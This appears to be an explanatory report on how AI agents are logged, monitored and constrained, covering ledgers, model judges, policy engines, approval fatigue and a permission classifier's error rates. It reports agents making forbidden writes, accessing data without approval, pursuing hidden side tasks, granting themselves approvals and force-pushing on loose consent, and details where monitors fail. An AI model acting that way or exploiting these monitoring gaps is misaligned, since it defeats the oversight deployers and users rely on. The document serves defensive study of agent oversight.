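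Governments and researchers have mostly had to rely on public data. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. A language model sorted them into tools for reading data, reasoning about it, and taking action. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Stein also tracked payment tools in a trial with the UK's financial authorities.

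This method shows what agents are being equipped to do, but not what they have done. Downloads count installations, so they don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Download figures were available for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and exclude tools that run remotely. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what businesses use every day.

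### Checking old records against new rules

Deployers often learn which rule they needed after something has gone wrong. They may then want to check thousands of stored trajectories against it, for instance to see whether any agent emailed an address the user had never mentioned. Having a model reread every trajectory for every new rule takes a lot of compute.

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method in *Write Once, Check Many*. One model reads each trajectory once, without knowing the rules, and writes a factual summary called a ledger. Later, a second model reads the ledger and one rule, and gives a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The team used 900 trajectories, 300 from each of three benchmarks: SHADE-Arena, where half the runs include a side task the user didn't ask for, and the customer-service tests τ-bench and τ²-bench. A script worked out the correct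 verdicts from the tool logs.

If writing a ledger costs *w* tokens, checking a rule against the full trajectory costs *t*, and checking it against the ledger costs *l*, the ledger is cheaper once the number of rules *k* satisfies:

*k* > *w* / (*t* − *l*)

On SHADE-Arena, *w* was about 32,000, *t* about 30,000 and *l* about 2,100, so the ledger saved tokens from the second rule onwards. Checking eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per trajectory with a ledger and 240,000 with rereading. This saving depends on rules arriving one at a time. When the team put ten rules for a set of calendar tasks into a single request, rereading used about as many tokens as the ledger and was about as accurate.

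The shorter record didn't make the reader less accurate on the main tests, and sometimes made it more accurate. The tests measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that a trajectory that breaks the rule gets a higher suspicion score than one that doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing. Ledgers written as continuous prose did significantly better than having the same model reread the trajectory on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the other four. On SHADE-Arena rules that combined several facts, the ledger reader scored 0.777, compared with 0.706 for the same model rereading and 0.713 for a larger model rereading. Most of this gain came from one rule, the ban on emailing people the user hadn't mentioned. Rereading did about as well as the ledger when the model first had to list the relevant actions, but the model had to repeat that work for every rule.

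The failures show what a ledger should record. One fixed-template ledger condensed ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount needed to check a spending rule. Across 611 actions with a recipient, amount or file, prose ledgers kept that detail next to the action 71% of the time, compared with 30% for template ledgers by the same model. On τ²-bench, where customers also operate tools, ledgers often omitted who had acted, which caused most of the false alarms for one rule.

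A plain script that lists every call with its inputs did better than the ledgers on τ-bench rules about single actions, at lower cost. But it left out the user's messages and did no better than guessing on rules that combined facts. Ledgers also did worse than rereading the raw trajectory when the evidence was in long command outputs or the text of an email. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore advise organisations to keep the raw trajectories, because later checks that rely on a ledger can't use facts it left out.

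### Judging by the result, the transcript or the writes

Even a complete record is little use if whoever judges it looks at the wrong part. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service episodes for an airline and a shop, using agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and judged them in three ways. Final-state scoring compared the database at the end with an answer key. A model acting as judge read the transcript, as judges commonly do in deployed services that have no answer key. A simple write check, which used no model, compared whether the task called for a change to the data with whether the agent made one.

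The judge, running on GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of episodes, but agreed with final-state scoring in only 56.2%. Of the 1,007 episodes that final-state scoring failed, it passed 929. Two people, Im and a colleague, then labelled 120 episodes by hand. In 11 of these the agent had made a forbidden write, such as cancelling a booking when the policy required it to refuse. The results below come from these 120 episodes, with the judges reading the full transcripts:

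| Method | Forbidden writes it passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about writing it caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes it failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |
| Judge, GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Write check | 0 | 24 | 2 |

The weaker judge seems to have approved an episode if the conversation was polite and ended smoothly. Giving it the policy document made almost no difference, while giving the policy to GPT-5.6 Sol made it reject most of the correct work as well. The two human annotators agreed on whether an episode complied with the policy only 74% of the time, even after meeting to align their criteria. On that question, no automatic method did better than always answering "compliant".

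The write check was bound to score perfectly on forbidden writes, because Im counted an episode as a forbidden write only if the agent had changed data in a task that called for no change, which is precisely what the check detects. The judges' misses are more informative. The check missed 29 of the 53 wrong decisions, and in 25 of those 29 the agent made a change the task called for, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Agent A7's early change of address is the same kind of error, and final-state scoring would miss it too.

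The write check is also harder to use outside a benchmark. Im suggests that a deployer could specify in advance whether each type of request should lead to a change. But whether an airline should cancel a booking on request depends on the fare and the timing, so knowing the type of request isn't enough. Someone would have to turn those conditions into rules that software can test.

Im also tried adding gates, in which a model checked the evidence before each write, asked the agent to correct any write it rejected, and stopped the episode as a last resort. Without gates, forbidden writes occurred in 60 of 540 episodes, 58 of them at the airline. With all the gates on, none of eight comparisons showed a statistically significant effect. In the shop, where there were almost no forbidden writes to prevent, the GPT-4.1 agent tended to do worse with the gates on, with 17 episodes going from success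 to failure and 4 from failure to success.

The traces suggest why. The checking model was given only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode the order's status came at character 950, so the model couldn't confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. In another, a limit on the number of messages cut out the step where the customer had proved their identity. Im did not repair the gates and rerun the test, or measure how much of the overall result this fault explains, so the finding is weak evidence about well-built gates. It does give deployers a reason to record what a check was shown along with its verdict, because without that record these episodes would look like failures by the agent.

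### Storage, processing and review

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that regulators and developers assume real-time monitoring that isn't yet mature enough for the scale at which companies deploy agents. In their example of a bank whose agents verify new clients, logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive, and the data is spread across companies that don't share it. Software that looks for failures adds computing costs, and people still have to review what it flags.

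They give no figure for the cost of logging, but storage alone is probably not the obstacle. The median SHADE-Arena trajectory is about 27,800 tokens, or roughly 110 kilobytes of text at four characters per token, so a million of them would fit on a laptop. Logging every request in full takes more space, because each request repeats the conversation so far. Over a task with 50 equal steps, this stores about 25 times as much text as logging each step once. Processing the logs costs more than storing them, since checking a million trajectories against a single rule would mean reading about 30 billion tokens.

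Srikumar and Nguyen illustrate how much computing automated detection requires by citing an increase of over 20% from Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the figure as 23.7%. Those classifiers screen conversations for attempts to get forbidden content out of a model, so the figure is at best a rough guide to the computing needed to monitor actions. Srikumar and Nguyen add that Anthropic has since cut the increase to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what the first check flags. This reduction considerably weakens the argument based on computing requirements.

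Review time looks like the more serious constraint, although the figure they use to illustrate it is dated and does not come from people reviewing AI agents. They write that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. This comes from a survey of 468 full-time analysts at companies with at least 500 employees, run by Tines, which sells automation to such teams. *How frustrated and burned out are security analysts?* (Help Net Security) reports the result as "some level of burnout". Tines published the survey in 2022 (Hinchy, 2022, *Voice of the SOC Analyst report 2022*), and its 2023 edition gives 63% (Hinchy, 2024, *How to tackle burnout at the source in the security operations center*).

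When violations are rare, most of the trajectories a monitor flags can be false alarms. In Nagarajan and colleagues' study, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations of SHADE-Arena's combined rules at a threshold that wrongly flagged at most 10% of compliant trajectories. At those rates, if 1% of 10,000 trajectories broke such a rule, it would catch 60 of the 100 violations and raise up to 990 false alarms. A reviewer would open up to about 17 compliant trajectories for every real violation and would never see the other 40 violations.

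Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes deployments more heavily rather than logging every reasoning step and tool call. They point to network security, where engineers may record one packet of data in a thousand. Sampling works for estimating traffic volume, but a deployer who logged one action in a thousand would have a 0.1% chance of recording the one that deleted a database. A deployer can log every action that changes something in full, because these actions are few and easy to record, and log less of the agent's reasoning and routine reads.

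### Privacy and the power of whoever holds the logs

A record of what an agent did for someone is largely a record of that person's life or business, and may include their emails, purchases and medical questions. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could make people easier to watch, because so much activity passes through a few providers. Ledgers are meant to preserve names, amounts and recipients, so they need the same access controls as the trajectories they summarise.

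One way to protect privacy is to collect less, since some purposes require only a record that an agent used a tool, without the inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting how much detail each party can see and how many records it can open. For example, a regulator might get totals by default and identifiable records only after showing a compelling need. These limits hinder the investigations that logs are meant to support. Customers who want confidentiality ask for early deletion, but an agent's harm may surface months later. Removing recipients' addresses would protect their privacy but make it impossible to check whether the agent followed the rule against emailing strangers.

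If banks and other services accepted only agents from approved providers, people might have to use an agent that logs far more than it needs to or works badly in their language. Chan and colleagues propose free, open tools for issuing identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that made security certificates free for websites. They also suggest starting with voluntary standards and limiting any requirements to high-risk services and larger businesses.

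Some critics would rather constrain agents than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints require someone to predict the failure, while monitoring is meant for failures nobody predicted. This is a good reason to keep records, but not to rely on them for predictable failures, such as an agent deleting a live database.

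## Limits that do not depend on the agent's compliance

A deployer who can predict a failure can enforce the rule against it in software instead of relying on the prompt. Violations of an instruction add up as an agent takes more actions, but an enforced limit doesn't depend on how often the agent tries to exceed it. If every refund passes through a program that rejects amounts above $200, the program will block a $900 refund however many times the agent proposes it. The limit still applies if a summary of the agent's context omits the instruction or the deployer switches to a new model. The deployer still has to test the program and look for ways around it, but that is easier than running an agent 30,000 times to check whether it follows an instruction.

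Runtime verification checks a running system against written rules. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that language models are natural candidates for it. Their outputs vary, their developers keep updating them, and their reasoning is too opaque for anyone to prove in advance how they will behave. Runtime verification doesn't need such a proof because it checks their actions as they happen.

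### Tools, credentials, sandboxes and caps

The simplest limit is to withhold a tool. An agent that answers questions about orders needs to read them but doesn't need to issue refunds. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, includes an automatic filter in which a language model reads the user's request and picks the tools the agent may use. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on 97 harmless tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The share of tasks completed fell from 79.0% to 72.4%, presumably because the filter sometimes removed a tool the agent needed. Withholding a tool achieves little if another tool can do the same job. A coding agent with a command line can delete files whether or not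 it has a tool called "delete file".

Narrow credentials help with that problem. A credential is a password, key or token that a server uses to decide what its holder may do. If the agent's credential allows it to read orders but not change them, the server will reject a change whichever tool or script the agent uses. A credential can also expire after an hour or at the end of a task, so an agent that finds an old one can't use it. The deployer can also keep the credential away from the agent altogether. For example, FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, can approve a web request and then add a credential to it.

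A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a copy of a project's files on a machine with no network connection. Mistakes inside it damage only the copy. But most useful agents eventually have to affect something outside the sandbox, and every opening that allows this can also let mistakes out. Palumbo and colleagues object that sandboxes are usually too coarse. A sandbox can block all external email, but it can't let through an email with a public report while stopping one with a customer list.

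Spending and rate caps limit how much an agent can do in total. Suppose a shop caps each refund at $200 and its agent can issue 100 a day. The agent could still give away $20,000 in a day unless the shop also caps the daily total, say at $2,000. The second cap matters because an overeager agent whose $600 refund is refused might issue three $200 refunds instead. Limiting an agent to ten email deletions an hour gives its user time to notice a mistake.

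### One rule, step by step

A policy engine is software that checks each proposed action against written rules before the action runs. The policy engine FORGE records messages, tool calls and results, and tracks which of these could have influenced later ones. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. If any rule denies an action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. If no rule applies, FORGE applies the deployer's default.

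Suppose the shop where agent A7 works has a rule against refunds above $200 without a verified identity. In simplified notation similar to FORGE's, the rule would be:

```
Deny(a) :- is_tool(a, "issue_refund"),
           tool_arg(a, "amount") > 200,
           not IdentityVerified(customer_of(a)).
```

This denies action *a* if all three conditions on the right hold. When a customer asks for $340 back on order 512, the check runs as follows:

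1. The model proposes a refund of $340, which triggers the check. The software holds the call before it reaches the payment service.
2. The engine gathers the facts. It reads the amount from the call, looks up who placed order 512, and searches the session's record for a successful identity check on that customer. It ignores any claim by the agent that it has checked.
3. The amount is above $200 and there is no successful check on record, so the engine denies the refund.
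4. The engine returns a message to the agent: "Blocked: refunds above $200 need a verified identity. This session has no successful check for this customer. Run the identity check, then try again."

The agent asks for the customer's date of birth, the account tool confirms it, and the same refund goes through on the second attempt.

Agents are much more likely to comply when a denial explains the objection. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy engine on 190 simulated stretches of coding work, 114 of which contained a violation. Agents complied after 97.7% of the violations it detected when the engine explained its objection, compared with 31.4% when it returned a generic denial. However, wrongful interventions in the 76 harmless stretches rose from 1 to 18 with explanations. A language model judged these outcomes, and people reviewed a sample.

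### Customer service and drug-safety research

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview attempted each task four times with FORGE and four times without it, always with the company's policy in their prompt. In 199 of the 1,968 runs with FORGE, about 10%, the agent still proposed at least one action that the coded rules rejected. These actions included sending refunds to the wrong payment method and adding bags the customer hadn't requested.

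The agent still completed the task in 160 of those 199 runs. Overall, FORGE raised task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, though the second gain is small enough to be noise and Gemini did slightly worse in both. Blocking actions can raise success because a wrongly cancelled booking fails the task, while a refused cancellation lets the agent try again. Im's gates did worse, but they relied on a model's judgement and had a fault in what the model was shown. FORGE's checks typically took less than a millisecond.

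Palumbo and colleagues also ran 15 trials of a system in which several GPT-4.1 agents looked for links between drugs and health problems. The agents needed a supervisor's approval in each session before reading US drug-label data. They made 40 unauthorised accesses without FORGE and none with it. FORGE is designed to block such accesses, so it is more informative that all 15 answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE raised the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents per trial, mainly because blocked agents had to go back for approval.

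FORGE guarantees that an action its rules deny will not run, provided that every relevant action passes through the check before it takes effect and that the facts the engine consults are accurate. It does not guarantee that the deployer wrote the right rules.

### Simulated evacuation missions

An agent sometimes cannot complete its task without breaking a rule. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated medical evacuations in which a planner had to deliver a casualty's record quickly, but some facilities were not allowed to receive it. A "shield" applied each proposed action to a copy of the simulated world, checked the result against the rules, and carried out the action only if the result complied.

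The planner broke a rule in 77.0% of 400 missions without the shield and in none with it. The shield also reduced completed deliveries from 100% to 85.0% of missions. All 60 lost deliveries were in missions where the planner could not reach a permitted facility, so the shield prevented only deliveries that would have broken the rules. When the shield blocked an action in the other missions, the planner found a permitted way to deliver the record.

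The planner was a fixed script that didn't know the rules, so 77.0% is not an estimate of how often a language model would break them. Kekatos and colleagues also tried a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the planner. In ordinary missions it reached the prohibited state in 1 of 12 runs without the shield and none of 12 with it, which is too few runs to show a difference. The shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission in these runs, so it can hinder an agent that would rarely have done harm. It protects only against actions that pass through it, and it needs accurate information about the state of the world and about who issued each approval.

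### Commands whose effects are hard to predict

Software can read a refund's amount and recipient, but a shell command may start a script that does almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the same file, and runs the upload command again. The two commands are identical, but only the first is acceptable.

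Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the program's requests to the operating system. It holds outgoing network traffic while it translates those requests into simple actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". Each file carries a label such as "public" or "sensitive", and copying a file also copies its label. If the rules allow all the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real system and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards them. In the example, the report becomes sensitive when the agent copies the inventory into it, so Tether blocks the second upload.

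Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded trajectories from two benchmarks of coding and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 trajectories in which the agent also had a harmful side task, and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked, for instance while installing software. Another 17 involved commands such as searching every file, which Tether treats as reading secret files too. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a model to judge actions, blocked 91.6% of the same harmful trajectories and 9.7% of the harmless ones.

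These figures exclude trajectories whose actions Tether couldn't fully trace, such as those with background processes or database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined the rules using benchmark trajectories, so the rate of false blocks may be higher on new work. Because the trajectories were recorded, the agent couldn't respond to a refusal, so the test doesn't show how many blocked tasks it could still have finished.

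Tether aims for a more ambitious guarantee than FORGE. It uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove properties of its rules, such as that no sequence of allowed actions brings secret data into the agent's context. But the proofs cover the simplified actions, so they apply to real commands only if the tracing layer translates those commands correctly. The team found gaps in that layer during testing and fixed them.

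### Wrong rules, missing rules and other routes

Kekatos and colleagues found several mistakes in their own system. One caused the shield to refuse all 33 legitimate requests to open a data channel in a set of generated tests, because two parts of the software looked up the same approval under different names. The hand-written tests had missed this because none of them included a valid approval. A deployer therefore has to test that a limit allows legitimate actions as well as that it blocks forbidden ones.

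Another mistake was to overlook some of the tools that could break the rule. The shield checked where the agent sent a casualty's record, but it did not check the tools for creating a record, replicating one or writing a summary, which could also put the information in a forbidden place. An agent exposed one of these gaps by chance when it took its steps in an unexpected order. Kekatos and colleagues now test every tool that can place a record. For the refund rule, the equivalent would be to check whether the agent can also issue store credit, cancel a charge or change an order's price.

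The agent also granted itself the approval that a rule required. The refund rule would fail in the same way if agent A7 had a tool for marking customers as verified. The fix was to record who issued each approval and ignore those issued by the agent.

An engine such as FORGE enforces only the rules it is given. The τ²-Bench policies tell agents to make one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues did not include this in FORGE's rules. Among airline turns with tool calls, the share containing more than one call was almost the same without FORGE (34.5%) as with it (34.0%).

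### What code can and cannot express

To find out how many of the rules people give to agents could become software checks, Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. AI agents classified the rules, and people spot-checked them. About 17% concerned only meaning or communication, such as a rule to explain one's reasoning before making changes. Software could in principle observe whether an agent followed the other 1,127. It would have to look inside files to check some of these. Others concern a single action or the order of several, such as running tests before saving a change to the project's history.

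An observable rule may still lack the information needed to enforce it. Only 26.4% of the 1,127 observable rules, or about 22% of all the rules, were specific enough to enforce as written, such as "Never push to main directly." Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the tests, and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved an update. Someone has to supply these details for each project or task. Tether used the same main rules across both benchmarks but still needed file labels and permitted destinations set for individual tasks.

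Zheng and colleagues propose that the agent write the detailed rules itself, since it has already read the project and the request. In their system, an agent can add rules but can't weaken those set by someone with more authority. This saves a lot of work, but the added rules then depend on the agent's understanding. In their tests, some violations were missed because the rules were too narrow, and overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 wrongful interventions.

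Code is good at testing amounts, destinations and sequences. It can't reliably determine whether a vague request, such as one to clean up old branches, covered a particular action. To follow the user's wishes more closely, FORGE's airline rules require confirmation before a booking changes. But they accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation and don't tie it to a particular booking, so a customer's "yes" to one change could satisfy the rule for another.

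Making rules stricter to compensate can make an agent much less useful. On the same harmless AgentDojo tasks, a policy that forbade consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted content cut completion from 79.0% to 32.2%. Under a more detailed policy, which checked whether the user had asked for the effect and where the target came from, the agent completed 57.3%.

### Bounding the worst outcome

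A limit can be useful even if it doesn't reflect what the user wants. If a server refuses to let an agent delete shared branches that the user did want deleted, the result is a short delay while someone with permission deletes them. Without the limit, an agent that guessed wrong about what the user wanted could destroy other people's work. The case for a limit is strongest when wrongly blocking an action does little harm and the action would be hard to reverse.

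A daily cap on refunds limits losses even if the software cannot determine which refunds are justified. Suppose an agent misreads the refund policy and tries to issue 500 unjustified refunds of $200 in one day. A $2,000 cap would reduce the shop's loss from $100,000 to at most $2,000. The cap would also block legitimate refunds once the agent reached it, so the shop should set it somewhat above a normal day's total and let staff raise it.

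Limits enforced by software work less well when the software cannot distinguish harmful actions from acceptable ones. Sistla and colleagues judge that 28.2% of trajectories in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other require a language model to inspect the content, because no rule about files or network traffic would separate good behaviour from bad. An agent allowed to edit a program can introduce a serious error without touching a forbidden file, and one allowed to email customers can send them wrong advice. A deployer could prevent both by removing the permissions, but then the agent could no longer do its job.

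## Approving or blocking an action before it runs

When no fixed rule can separate good actions from bad ones, a reviewer has to judge each action before it runs. Agent software has usually asked a person to allow or refuse each action, but more recently developers have given the decision to a second language model. Either reviewer can be judged by its catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions it stops, and by its false blocks, which are the harmless actions it stops. Both matter, because a reviewer that refused everything would have a perfect catch rate but would also block every harmless action.

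### Approval fatigue

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, and Anthropic concludes that many users click through them by reflex. This is usually called approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests.

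The contrast weakens the argument that users approve prompts because they trust the agent with everything. But how carefully people read prompts can't be judged from an approval rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who read every prompt carefully and refused only the harmful actions would approve 99.9% of them, so 97% is not high in itself. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger. In Claude Code, users who want changes to a plan turn it down by choosing "No, keep planning".

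Plans also give the reader more information, because they describe what the agent intends to do. Most approval prompts in commercial products instead show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. An approval rate alone doesn't show which of these is the reason.

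The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence that prompts tire them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules cover whole programming languages such as Python, and so allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts.

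*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the software approve actions automatically. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide (a few reports involved both). A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

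### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Measuring attention requires knowing which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

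The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the checker allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
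| Checker allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the checker could block a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the checker alone, and it requires a person to read every prompt. People blocked 6 of the 116 commands the checker missed. They would have blocked about 16 if they had been as likely to block those as any others, so the commands that got past the checker seem to have been harder for people too.

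Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but shorter sessions alone would not have made the testers good reviewers, because they missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this study, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the study. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to read a command before approving it than a developer who might lose a week's work. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, so the study could either understate or overstate how carefully developers check commands.

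Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points rather than the same people as they tire. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether it randomized the dangerous command's position.

Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for either side in this experiment, so the results cover only half of a reviewer's job. With 1,053 trials, chance could shift the human catch rate by only about two percentage points, so it can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. However, the size of the gap among developers working on their own projects is unknown.

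### What people catch with fewer requests and more information

People did much better in two independent experiments, though neither repeated Anthropic's design. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wanted an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. Several steps earlier, it had copied raw invoice rows into that file, but nothing in the request showed this.

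Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

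Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence, for instance that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, seemed to help further, but the evidence for this is weak. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

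More informative prompts also take longer to read. At these median times, a person who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 27 minutes on them with short descriptions and 55 minutes with the most informative version. Volunteers using the most informative version also rated the work more demanding and refused more of the harmless requests. Few developers would spend an hour a day on an agent's prompts, so this version makes more sense for a small number of important decisions.

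Even with the short description, the volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers probably did better because half the requests were unsafe and reviewing them was their only task. Someone who has seen several unsafe requests in a few minutes expects more, while a developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears.

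*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

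However, approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many real users would welcome, but only 12 let it read private messages. The overall rate therefore reflects both inattention and disagreement about what counts as going too far. None of the participants had their own money or messages at stake.

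Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach. Some had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular action, but still chose "ask" for that kind of action. They approved 24 of the 56 requests to take such actions. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the assistant asks, and people were often more permissive then than they had been beforehand.

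### How Claude Code's checker decides

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second language model reviews actions instead of the user. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of the checks, and Anthropic described the two stages of the model's review in March 2026. Together, they work as follows:

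1. The software applies the user's own rules for allowing, denying or asking about particular actions. It suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, since such a rule would let dangerous commands skip the checker.
2. Reading files and editing most files inside the project go ahead without review. These are the actions least likely to do lasting damage, because programmers can usually inspect and reverse edits to a project.
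3. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. The model gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block if in doubt. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
5. If the second review also goes against the action, the software refuses it and returns a denial with a reason. The agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

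In most sessions, Claude Code now gives the fixed text "Blocked by classifier" as the reason in step 5, instead of a written explanation. This may make denials less effective, since agents in Zheng and colleagues' tests complied far more often when a denial explained the objection. Users can also find it hard to interpret how an agent reacts to a denial. After a practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent carried on with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary.

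The checker receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions, apart from routine reads and searches. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action, can't influence the verdict. It also removes the results of earlier actions, mainly to keep out planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, putting the explanations and results back made the checker worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, the checker missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested.

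Because of this restricted view, the checker can lack context it needs to judge an action. If an agent tries to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the checker can't determine whether the agent found it in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since added some of the missing context. For example, before an agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, the software now reports to the checker whether there are any.

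Users can also state limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the checker treats this as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the checker rereads the restriction from the conversation each time, so compacting the conversation can remove it. Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule for limits that must be guaranteed.

### Error rates and the false blocks they imply

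In March 2026, Anthropic tested the checker, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The false-block rate was 0.4%. Anthropic also tested the checker on 52 real overeager actions, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. The checker may miss a larger share of those.

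In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but mistook a loosely related remark for consent. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code. The agent then tried to force-push over the branch's history, and the checker accepted the remark as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the checker treated that one approval as covering the new action. Anthropic tried rewriting the checker's instructions, but every rewrite did more harm than good.

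Even a low false-block rate produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and Anthropic's March rates apply:

| | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |

The full checker catches about 8 of the 10 harmful actions and wrongly blocks 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. About five out of six blocks are therefore mistakes, even though the checker blocks only about one harmless action in 250. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the checker would wrongly block about 40 harmless actions for less than one catch on average.

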